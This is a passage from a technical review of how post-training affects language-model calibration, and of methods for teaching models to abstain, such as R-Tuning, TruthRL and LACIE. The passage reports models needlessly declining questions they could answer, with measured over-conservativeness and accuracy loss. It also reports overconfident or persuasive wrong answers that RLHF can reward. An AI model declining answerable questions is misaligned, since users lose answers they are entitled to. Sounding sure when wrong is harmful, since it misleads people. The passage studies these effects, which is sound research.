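| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.409 → 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 → 0.069 | 0.266 → 0.105 | 0.405 → 0.231 |

Asking for alternative answers often improved calibration more than asking for a numerical confidence. When GPT-4 gave only one guess with its confidence, its ECE on SciQ was 0.201, hardly better than the 0.219 from sampling. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong.

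The stated probabilities were closer to the models' accuracy, but they did not consistently separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over all possible cut-offs. On SciQ, using stated confidence instead of sampled answers changed this score from 0.820 to 0.815 for GPT-4, from 0.752 to 0.763 for ChatGPT, and from 0.707 to 0.648 for Llama 2. So for the two OpenAI models, sampled answers sorted science questions about as well as stated confidence did, and asking for confidence improved how closely the probabilities matched accuracy.

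The results for Llama 2 are less hopeful. Tian and colleagues compared its base and chat versions and found that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE of the token probabilities and how well they separated correct answers from incorrect ones. This suggests that the output probabilities lost information about which answers were correct, as well as being inflated.

Overconfidence also varied a lot between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

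### Six pairs of open models

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the before-and-after comparison on six recent open models. They compared each base model with the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions. These releases have been through the developer's full post-training, not only supervised instruction tuning. The researchers tested the tuned versions both with and without the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. These are the results on MMLU:

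| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
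| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.027 of ECE. Most of the increase in calibration error therefore comes from the training, although ordinary users use tuned models in the chat format and so get both effects.

Llama 3.1 70B became moderately overconfident, while Gemma 3 4B ended up giving nearly every answer a probability close to 100% and getting 42% of them wrong. In all three families, the larger model's ECE rose at most about half as much as the smaller model's. This is partly because a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident.

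Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe this ECE as covering all four options, but the numbers fit a calculation based only on the chosen option. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option and is right 58% of the time has an ECE of about 0.42 when calculated over that option alone, and about 0.21 when calculated over all four.

On the same reading, the Brier scores show that in the chat format, four of the six tuned models' own probabilities are less useful than the model's overall accuracy, unless someone first corrects them for overconfidence. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy $a$ yields a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. All six base models beat this benchmark, but only the two Llama models still did after tuning.

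### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

If the information is only hidden, a different question should be able to bring some of it back. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the tuned models an MMLU question with one of its four options as the answer. In one condition the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and in the other it appeared in the user's message. They then measured confidence in three ways:

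- P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues, is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is correct.
- The model states a percentage.
- The model picks one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, by an average of 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. Sycophancy would have had the opposite effect, since a model that defers to users should be more confident in their answers. The researchers suggest that the model treats an answer's presence in its own turn as a sign that it had good reason to give it. The wording of the question may also contribute, because for percentages and phrases they asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

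The test suggests a cheap repair, which is to copy the model's answer into a new user message before asking how likely it is to be right. These are the average ECEs, which here do cover all four options:

| Method | Base model | Tuned, answer shown as its own | Tuned, answer shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

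The repair removes about half of the added error with P(True) and more with the other two methods.

Moving the answer to the user's message recovers information in some models and merely lowers every probability in others. Giving each of the four options 25% results in a Brier score of 0.1875, so a model can score lower only if it can tell right options from wrong ones. When confidence was expressed in phrases, moving the answer lowered Qwen3 4B's score from 0.476 to 0.060, far better than its base version's 0.360. The tuned model could clearly tell the options apart, but the first way of asking hadn't shown this. Qwen3 30B improved slightly more, from 0.492 to 0.064. With the same method, Llama 3.1 70B and both Gemma models stayed above 0.1875 even after the answer was moved.

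Stated confidence was also inconsistent across options. Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

This helps explain why stated percentages did so much worse here than in Tian and colleagues' study. That study scored only the model's best guess, and its most successful prompts made the model weigh several guesses together. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option separately, including the three wrong ones. The models also differed, and Tian and colleagues had found that stating confidence helped Llama 2 less consistently than it helped the GPT models.

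OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shows the same bias, so the bias isn't limited to small open models. Its confidence was 7.6 to 22.2 points higher when the answer was presented as its own, depending on the method. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the model with its base version, so this result doesn't show how much of the bias comes from post-training.

### Which stage does the harm

If developers knew which training stage causes the overconfidence, they would know what to change. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute it to instruction tuning. They trained the original LLaMA 7B model on two sets of instructions, then tested it on predicting ordinary text, naming entities in Wikipedia passages and answering MMLU questions. Alpaca, a set of examples written by an OpenAI model, harmed calibration more than human-written examples from OpenAssistant,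 which improved calibration on MMLU after the first pass through the data. In almost every setting, calibration got worse with further passes.

The paper attributes the difference to the similarity of Alpaca's examples, which grew out of only 175 human-written tasks. Training with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of extra ones, prevented most of the deterioration.

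Zhu and colleagues then ran PPO on the Alpaca-tuned model and found no significant further harm to calibration over three passes. This is weak evidence that RLHF does not harm calibration. They used LoRA for the PPO stage too, and their results show that LoRA protects calibration. They also started with the model that instruction tuning had damaged most, so its calibration had less room to get worse. In addition, GPT-4 rather than people ranked the responses used to train the reward model.

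Other results suggest that preference training causes the miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated. The Anthropic result also concerns RLHF models, and the biased reward models that Leng and colleagues found would raise verbalised confidence. The GPT-4 plots and the six pairs of open models can't show which stage is responsible, since they only compare models before and after the whole of post-training.

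Both stages can plausibly harm calibration, but in different ways. Instruction tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so it doesn't favour overconfidence in principle. But when a model sees the same few thousand examples repeatedly, each with a single answer, it can reduce the loss further by giving those answers a probability near 100%. That would explain why more passes over the data made Zhu and colleagues' models worse calibrated. Preference training and outcome rewards concentrate probability even on questions the model has never seen, because doing so maximises reward. How much each stage contributes will depend on the data and the amount of training. Researchers could test this directly on open model families such as Tülu 3, whose developers publish a version after each stage.

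### Signals inside the model

Kadavath and colleagues tried a third way of measuring a model's uncertainty, besides output probabilities and stated confidence. They added a small extra output to base models with up to 52 billion parameters, then trained each model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".

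On new trivia questions, the largest model tended to give higher scores to questions it could answer, with an AUC of 0.864, where 0.5 is chance. After training only on trivia, it had an AUC of 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on mathematical word problems. Its ability to rank questions therefore partly transferred to the new tasks, but its scores on them were often badly calibrated, usually too low.

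Such a predictor might only learn which questions are hard for every model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had been pretrained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so at least part of what it had learned was specific to itself. But these were base models, and the researchers retrained the whole network along with the new output. The experiment therefore shows what knowledge post-training could destroy and roughly what it takes to teach a model to predict its successes, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge survives post-training.

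*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), comes closer to answering that question because it studies a post-trained model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To trace what determines whether the model answers, the researchers looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features makes the model more likely to say that it can't answer, and is active by default when a user asks a question. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group, so the model says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It declines to answer for an invented name, Michael Batkin, because the default features stay active. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model said that Batkin played chess.

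This shows that a post-trained model can contain a working signal about what it knows and use it to decline to answer. The model's default of declining depends on the prompt being formatted as a conversation with an assistant, so post-training probably created that default, at least in part. This suggests that post-training can add caution as well as remove it.

The signal is crude, however, because it tracks whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model knows the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The researchers suggest that such errors happen when a familiar name switches off the default even though the model lacks the particular fact. They studied a few examples in one model and had no base version for comparison, so they can't say how much of the original information survived.

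*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence without changing any parameters. In principle this could work even if post-training had destroyed the tuned model's knowledge of its own uncertainty, because the base model still has that information. The correction should be least reliable where post-training changed the answer, since the base model's confidence then applies to a different answer. The researchers also warn that better calibration may lead people to trust wrong answers more.

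### From multiple choice to free-form answers

Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice exams, where a single token stands for a whole answer and the model only has to compare the options, which makes the task easier. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even their largest base model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples didn't help. A model can be well calibrated among four listed answers and still be poor at recognising that none of them is right, a skill closer to the one it needs before declining an open question.

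The main findings extend to short free-form answers. Nakkiran and colleagues used questions without answer options and again found that base models were better calibrated than post-trained ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were also more confident in their own answers on mathematical problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions with the options removed.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that written reasoning broke calibration even in base models. Their theory predicts this, because a model that hasn't yet worked through a problem can't estimate how likely it is to reach each answer. Most leading models now reason before answering, so some of their miscalibration may come from the reasoning rather than from post-training. Tian and colleagues likewise found that asking for reasoning first didn't improve the calibration of models' stated confidence.

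Confidence is harder to express for long answers, because a single percentage can't describe every claim. A biography may contain thirty, some certain and some guessed. Tian and colleagues suggest breaking long answers into short questions and checking each one. This could use whatever calibration a model has on short answers, but they tested only short factual questions and left the approach for later work.

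## Whether examples and preference data can teach a model when to decline

A model may have usable information about its own uncertainty and still give a confident guess, because its training never covered when to decline. Developers can try to fix this without changing the reward rule by adding training examples that express doubt, or preference pairs that favor the more accurate response. Kang and colleagues found that a model learns when to say "I don't know" only if its training examples pair that response with questions it can't answer. Developers therefore have to test which questions the model can answer before they write the examples.

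Researchers introduced the best-known methods in 2023 and 2024 and tested them on open models of that time, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The methods reduced errors, often by more than half, but many of the models also stopped answering questions they could have answered correctly. A test from October 2026 found the same problem.

### Sorting questions by what the model gets right

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, ask a pretrained model questions with known answers, once each. They then write a training example for each question, containing the question, the correct answer and a follow-up question about whether the model is sure. The example ends with "I am sure" if the model answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it didn't. For instance, if the model answered that the physicist Lee DuBridge worked in music, the example gives the correct answer, physics, but ends with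 "I am unsure". They train the model on all the examples with the ordinary next-token loss. The trained model answers a question and then outputs "I am sure" or "I am unsure", so a developer can withhold the doubtful answers.

This version still trains the model on answers it doesn't know, which can encourage it to make up answers. Another version replaces those answers with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known". A third needs no answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled "unsure".

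Zhang and colleagues tuned OpenLLaMA 3B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on datasets including ParaRel, which asks for facts such as a person's citizenship, and the MMLU exam. They scored the models by average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are correct. On types of ParaRel questions that were not in the training data, the 13B model scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary tuning. The 7B model scored slightly lower with R-Tuning than with ordinary tuning, 74.6 against 78.1.

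Training a model to express doubt also worked better than measuring its doubt afterwards. On the same questions, the 13B model scored 80.9 when trained with the version that needs no answer key, while an ordinarily tuned model that took its confidence from ten sampled answers per test question scored 69.1. The researchers offer only a tentative explanation for the difference. Stating doubt directly also takes less computation, because the model doesn't have to generate ten answers.

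### Right answers lost with the wrong ones

The downside of caution is clearest in the version that replaces unknown answers with refusals. The table below gives outcomes per 100 questions for LLaMA 13B, calculated from the accuracy and answer rates that Zhang and colleagues report. The last column gives the penalty per wrong answer at which the two models score equally, if a right answer earns one point and declining earns none.

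| Questions | Ordinary tuning: right / wrong | Refusal tuning: right / wrong / declined | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, kinds seen in training | 67 / 33 | 38 / 6 / 56 | 1.02 |
| ParaRel, new kinds | 42 / 58 | 23 / 7 / 70 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, subjects seen in training | 43 / 57 | 24 / 18 / 57 | 0.48 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 51 / 49 | 33 / 16 / 52 | 0.57 |

In the top row, refusal tuning raises the accuracy of the answers given from 67% to 87% and cuts wrong answers by more than four-fifths. But the model also gives 28 fewer right answers, about one for every error it avoids, so someone who can easily check an answer is better off with the ordinary model. The tradeoff is better in the other rows, where the model avoids two or three errors for each right answer lost.

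The R-Tuning models declined 87% to 99% of questions that have no answer, such as how long an invented animal called the Leogoteo lives, compared with 1% to 35% for models given ordinary tuning. Some of this may be a general reluctance to answer, since the refusal version also declined 70% of the answerable ParaRel questions of new kinds.

### Measuring over-caution

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, separate useful refusals from needless ones by comparing each response with what the model gave before training. Their measures are

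$$\text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{\text{right before, declined now}}{\text{right before}}$$

$$\text{prudence score} = \frac{\text{not right before, declined now}}{\text{not right before, not right now}}$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right before training and declines 9 of those 60 afterward. Its over-conservativeness is 15%. Of the other 40 questions, it now gets 5 right, declines 21 and gets 14 wrong, so its prudence score is 21 out of 35, or 60%. This score measures how often the model declines when it would otherwise fail, whereas Zhou and colleagues use "prudence" to mean the share of all responses that are not wrong.

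Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama 2 13B Chat to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions, then trained the model on those questions. Their simplest method, Absolute, treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right, and teaches the model to decline all other questions. Confidence-Verb also begins each known answer with a phrase that reflects how often the model got the question right. Multisample keeps all ten samples and replaces only the wrong ones with refusals, so a question the model gets right three times in ten appears three times with an answer and seven times with a refusal.

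They tested the models on TriviaQA and on unambiguous questions from Natural Questions. Each cell gives the result for TriviaQA, then for Natural Questions.

| Method | Prudence score | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 74% / 50% |
| Prompt that permits declining | 34% / 20% | 13% / 5% | 65% / 47% |
| Absolute | 48% / 31% | 10% / 10% | 71% / 48% |
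| Confidence-Verb | 59% / 51% | 11% / 14% | 73% / 50% |
| Multisample | 68% / 65% | 16% / 24% | 69% / 44% |

Allowing a model to decline achieves much less than training it to. Multisample has the highest prudence score on both sets, and the researchers rank it first because their overall score weights prudence and avoiding over-caution equally. On the unfamiliar set, however, the model trained with Multisample declines nearly a quarter of the questions it used to answer correctly, or about 12 of every 100 questions. Confidence-Verb keeps almost all of the original accuracy.

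The training barely changed the model's helpfulness on other tasks. GPT-4 rated the original model 8.62 out of 10 and the Multisample model 8.56. But those tasks were requests such as summaries and creative writing, so the ratings are weak evidence of how needless refusals affect people who ask factual questions.

### Labels that go stale

Refusal labels are based on what the model could answer before training, but training changes what it can answer. LLaMA 13B got 42% of the ParaRel questions right before any tuning and 67% after ordinary tuning. The version trained to refuse answered only 44%. It seems to have learned to decline about as many questions as the untuned model missed, including many it could have answered after ordinary tuning.

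On MMLU, ordinary tuning raised accuracy by less than two points on the subjects in the training set, so stale labels explain little of the loss there. Lucky guesses may explain more of it, since the refusal version declined 57 questions and lost 19 correct answers, and random guessing among four options would have got about 14 of those 57 right.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, tested how much a model changes when training adds no new facts. They tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on MMLU questions that it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability it gave the right option then rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below 50%. Some of these increases may be small, so the share of questions that changed from wrong to right may be much lower.

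They also found many pairs of questions that the model represented almost identically, though one was labeled with an answer and the other with a refusal. Training on such pairs makes it harder for the model to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. They cite an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which refusal tuning cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%.

Their remedy, CRaFT, begins with a trial round of tuning and drops the refusal label from any question on which the model improved. It then selects training examples of refusing from the questions where the model is least certain, and examples of answering from those where it is right and most certain. Zhu and colleagues report that this reduces needless refusals. But because the refusal examples favour questions where the model is uncertain, it gets few examples of declining where it is consistently wrong,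 and users have the least warning of those errors.

Later work still uses the starting model to decide which questions the tuned model should decline. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) defines unknown questions as those the model answered wrongly before tuning, and evaluates the tuned model by whether it declines them. The tuned model is therefore expected to decline these questions even if it can now answer them. Yang and colleagues avoid this by leaving newly correct answers out of the prudence score. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) instead builds its training set from the model's internal beliefs, to reduce both needless refusals and hallucinations.

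### Transfer to new subjects

Developers can't write example refusals for every subject, so a model has to learn to decline questions on subjects those examples don't cover. Zhang and colleagues call declining a "meta-skill" because R-Tuning on five datasets also helped on a sixth. Yang and colleagues tested a version of their method in which the model states its confidence as a number. The model declined 87% of questions about scientific papers too new for it to know, and wrongly declined 5% of questions it was likely to know. Those questions are the extremes, and the results on Natural Questions suggest that models have more trouble with subjects they partly know.

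In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), models trained to abstain on questions about time-dependent facts improved only partly on unrelated tests. Training on the easier questions increased correct abstentions in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but training on the harder ones helped only the larger model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention transfers poorly and that further fine-tuning can erode it. But *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that got better at declining unanswerable questions from a dataset absent from its training, with almost no change in accuracy on the answerable ones. It learned this through reinforcement learning as well as examples.

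Models that look things up need to judge whether they and their documents together can supply an answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts R-Tuning to this case by training the model to refuse when it doesn't know the answer even with the documents. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests how well existing abstention-tuned models cope with such questions. These are its results for two models tuned with a method called Trust-Align:

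| | 3B, before → after | 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 35.7% → 89.3% | 57.0% → 89.7% |
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 49.1% → 22.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% |
| Accuracy on the answerable questions attempted | 50.3% → 52.2% | 60.5% → 57.4% |

After tuning, the models attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, and their accuracy on those hardly changed. It would have risen sharply, as it did for R-Tuning on ParaRel, if they had mainly declined questions they would have got wrong. This suggests that they chose which answerable questions to decline almost at random. *DeclineCraft* tests how well these models transfer to tasks they weren't built for, so it doesn't measure the method at its best.

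### Ranking long answers by their supported claims

A model's biography or medical explanation mixes true and false claims, so declining the whole request would withhold the true ones too. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the model to prefer the more accurate of its own drafts. People are too slow to rank the drafts, since professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for one biography.

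The procedure samples several responses to each prompt, and GPT-3.5 splits each response into single claims. A small model then checks each claim against Wikipedia, and the response's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. In every pair of responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred response, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. Ten biographies for each of 296 people yield up to 13,320 pairs without any human labels.

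A second version needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, has the base model answer it 20 times, and scores the claim by the share of answers that match the most common one. This method relies on the base model's calibration and can't detect a falsehood that the base model repeats consistently.

Tian and colleagues used Llama 1 and Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per response.

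| Model and training | Biographies: right / wrong | Medical answers: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, examples only | 13.8 / 12.2 | 10.8 / 6.3 |
| Llama 1, Wikipedia ranking | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.9 / 4.5 |
| Llama 1, confidence ranking | 10.6 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 6.9 |
| Llama 2, examples only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia ranking | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| Llama 2, confidence ranking | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |
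| Llama 2 Chat (Meta's RLHF) | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 |

Compared with training on examples alone, ranking responses against Wikipedia reduced wrong claims without reducing correct ones. Human checkers confirmed the gain for Llama 1, rating 85% of the claims in its biographies correct, up from 58%. Ranking by confidence raised the share of correct claims in all four sets of responses, but the number of correct claims fell in three of them, including by almost a quarter in Llama 1's biographies.

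The score allows this kind of loss because it is the share of a response's claims that are true. A response with three claims, all true, scores 100%, while one with 18 true claims and 2 false ones scores 90%. The score also gives "she was a musician" the same weight as the exact date of her first concert. A model can therefore raise its score by saying less or by being vaguer.

The ranking also treats a whole response as good or bad. If the preferred biography contains two false sentences, ordinary DPO may make those sentences more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the correct sentences of the preferred response and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses factuality preferences for summaries.

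### Training answers from the model's own knowledge

Training a model on more accurate answers can make it less accurate. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports this result from a pilot study with Llama 2 7B. When the model could search for documents, 55% of the claims in its biographies were correct, compared with 39% without search. Yet training on the better biographies produced a less accurate model (36%) than training on the model's own unaided ones (38%). The gap was much larger with DPO. Ranking the searched biographies above the unaided ones cut accuracy to 24%, while ranking the model's own drafts by accuracy raised it to 42%. This fits Schulman's argument, since the searched biographies probably contained facts the model didn't have.

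FLAME applies this lesson to general instruction tuning. A model sorts 3,200 instructions by whether they call for facts. If an instruction does, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, the training answer comes from the pretrained model, prompted with five human-written examples. Other instructions, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep their human-written answers. The DPO stage then combines ordinary preference pairs with pairs ranked by factual accuracy. It drops any factuality pair whose two responses differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

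These results are for biographies written by Llama 2 70B. The win rate is how often an automatic judge preferred the model's responses to the standard model's on 805 general tasks.

| Training | Right claims | Wrong claims | Share right | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model with five examples) | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% | – |
| Standard tuning and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Standard tuning, DPO on factuality only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
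| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Training on factuality alone made the biographies about a fifth shorter than standard DPO did, removed correct claims as well as wrong ones, and reduced the win rate. FLAME kept the detail and the win rate, but its biographies still contained twice as many wrong claims as the base model's. It recovered only about half of the accuracy lost in standard post-training.

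Some of FLAME's gain comes from saying less about obscure subjects. Asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one. A shorter answer is a sensible response to ignorance, and it gives the reader more information than a refusal. Lin and colleagues left the usual penalty for very short answers out of their accuracy score, so only the win rate would show that a model had become too brief.

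### Training for the listener

An uncertain answer can still be useful if its wording warns the reader. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) train a model on how a listener would interpret its answers. PPO-M and PPO-C adjust rewards according to a stated confidence score, while LACIE takes into account every cue in the text, including tone, detail and invented backstories, such as a memory of seeing a film in the theatre.

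The researchers had Mistral 7B answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second copy of the model played the listener. It saw each response with the answer itself blanked out, so that it had to judge by the wording, and estimated how likely it was to accept the answer. The method then ranks the responses to each question:

1. Right answers that the listener accepts, and wrong answers that it rejects, tie for best.
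2. Right answers that the listener rejects come next.
3. Wrong answers that the listener accepts come last.

DPO on about 14,000 pairs ranked in this way teaches the model to sound sure only when it is right. The ranking puts persuasive wrong answers last, whereas such answers could win approval in the RLHF experiments of Wen and colleagues. Oddly, it also puts a wrong answer that sounds doubtful above a right answer that sounds doubtful. In practice, accuracy on the questions the models still answered stayed about the same.

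The effect carried over to people. Five annotators judged answers to about 80 trivia questions from each version of Mistral 7B, not counting questions whose answers they knew. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the LACIE model, but about the same number of right answers (31 and 30). This is a small test of one model, but it directly measures whether wrong answers mislead people.

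LACIE also taught the model to decline, although no training example showed a model declining. Mistral 7B gave no answer to 25% of the test questions, up from 1%, mostly on questions the original model did badly on. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful responses rose from 27% to 55%, while the share of informative ones fell from 99% to 90%. Training on correctness alone, without the listener, raised the truthful share only to 39%.

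The gain was smaller for a model that was already chat-trained. With Llama 3 70B Instruct, LACIE raised the AUC of the listener's confidence from 0.61 to 0.70, but the share of right answers the listener accepted fell from 98% to 87%. The Mistral model also learned some undesirable ways of sounding sure. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason for answering December with 100% confidence.

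## Whether a reward that penalises wrong answers removes the trade-off

Refusal labels can become outdated as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's current answers, but for the model to learn to abstain, "I don't know" has to score higher than an answer that is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues proposed such scoring for tests. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams used it to train small open models, which then made far fewer errors. However, the models also declined some questions they could have answered correctly, and under some rewards they stopped answering altogether.

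### The threshold a reward sets

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns $a$ and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1-p)\lambda$ on average. This is more than $a$ when

$$p > t = \frac{a+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $a = 0$, this is the threshold from Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves $t$ unchanged. It also leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Under GRPO, then, the three reward values affect the advantages only through $t$.

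A hypothetical model is asked 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of answering each of the first 40 correctly, 60% for each of the next 30 and 20% for each of the last 30.

| Right / declined / wrong | Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 0.5 | 56 | 14 | 30 |
| 1 / 0.5 / −1 | 0.75 | 38 | 2 | 60 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 loses 6 right answers and avoids 24 wrong ones, which most users would accept. Raising it again to 0.75 loses 18 right answers and avoids 12 wrong ones. The designer is trading coverage against error, and no choice of rewards gives this model both 62 right answers and 2 wrong ones. That would require a more accurate model, or one whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply. If the model's confidence did not separate them at all, and every answer got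 a 62% chance of being right, it would answer everything at a threshold of 0.5 and nothing at 0.75.

In the earlier GRPO example, two of eight responses are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The outcome reward gave "I don't know" an advantage of −0.58. A three-way reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer raises that to +0.44. If five answers are right and two are wrong, the three-way reward gives "I don't know" an advantage of −0.44. If all seven are wrong, the outcome reward provides no signal, but the three-way reward gives "I don't know" an advantage of 2.65, so training now pushes the model hardest towards declining on questions it never gets right.

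### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested this rule with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, both with and without retrieved documents. These are Llama's results on CRAG with documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Examples with correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
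| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| GRPO, 1 if right and −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-way reward, training with the three-way reward halved the number of wrong answers and reduced right answers by fewer than four per 100 questions. On a subset of questions that almost no method got right, the TruthRL model declined to answer 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward was wrong nearly every time.

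The TruthRL model was also cautious on three question sets absent from training, but with a larger loss of accuracy. On average, it was wrong on 19% of those questions, compared with 50% for the model trained with the two-way reward, and right on 40%, compared with 50%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, TruthRL raised accuracy slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%, and reduced errors from 16.3% to 12.7%, whereas R-Tuning's model declined to answer 91% of the problems.

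Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining, which moves the threshold:

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The paper concludes that 0 is the best setting, but it ranks the models by right answers minus wrong ones, the same rule the middle model was trained on. Anyone who would give up more than about 1.7 right answers to avoid one wrong answer should prefer the model in the bottom row.

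In another variant, the researchers first sampled 256 responses to each question, then gave a full point for declining any question the model had never answered correctly in those samples. This made the results on CRAG slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the labels became outdated as the model learned during training, a weakness that refusal examples share.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

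A threshold built into the reward becomes part of the model, so a developer who later wants more caution has to train again. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to answer every question and state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Whoever uses the model can decide afterwards which answers to ignore. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

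$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

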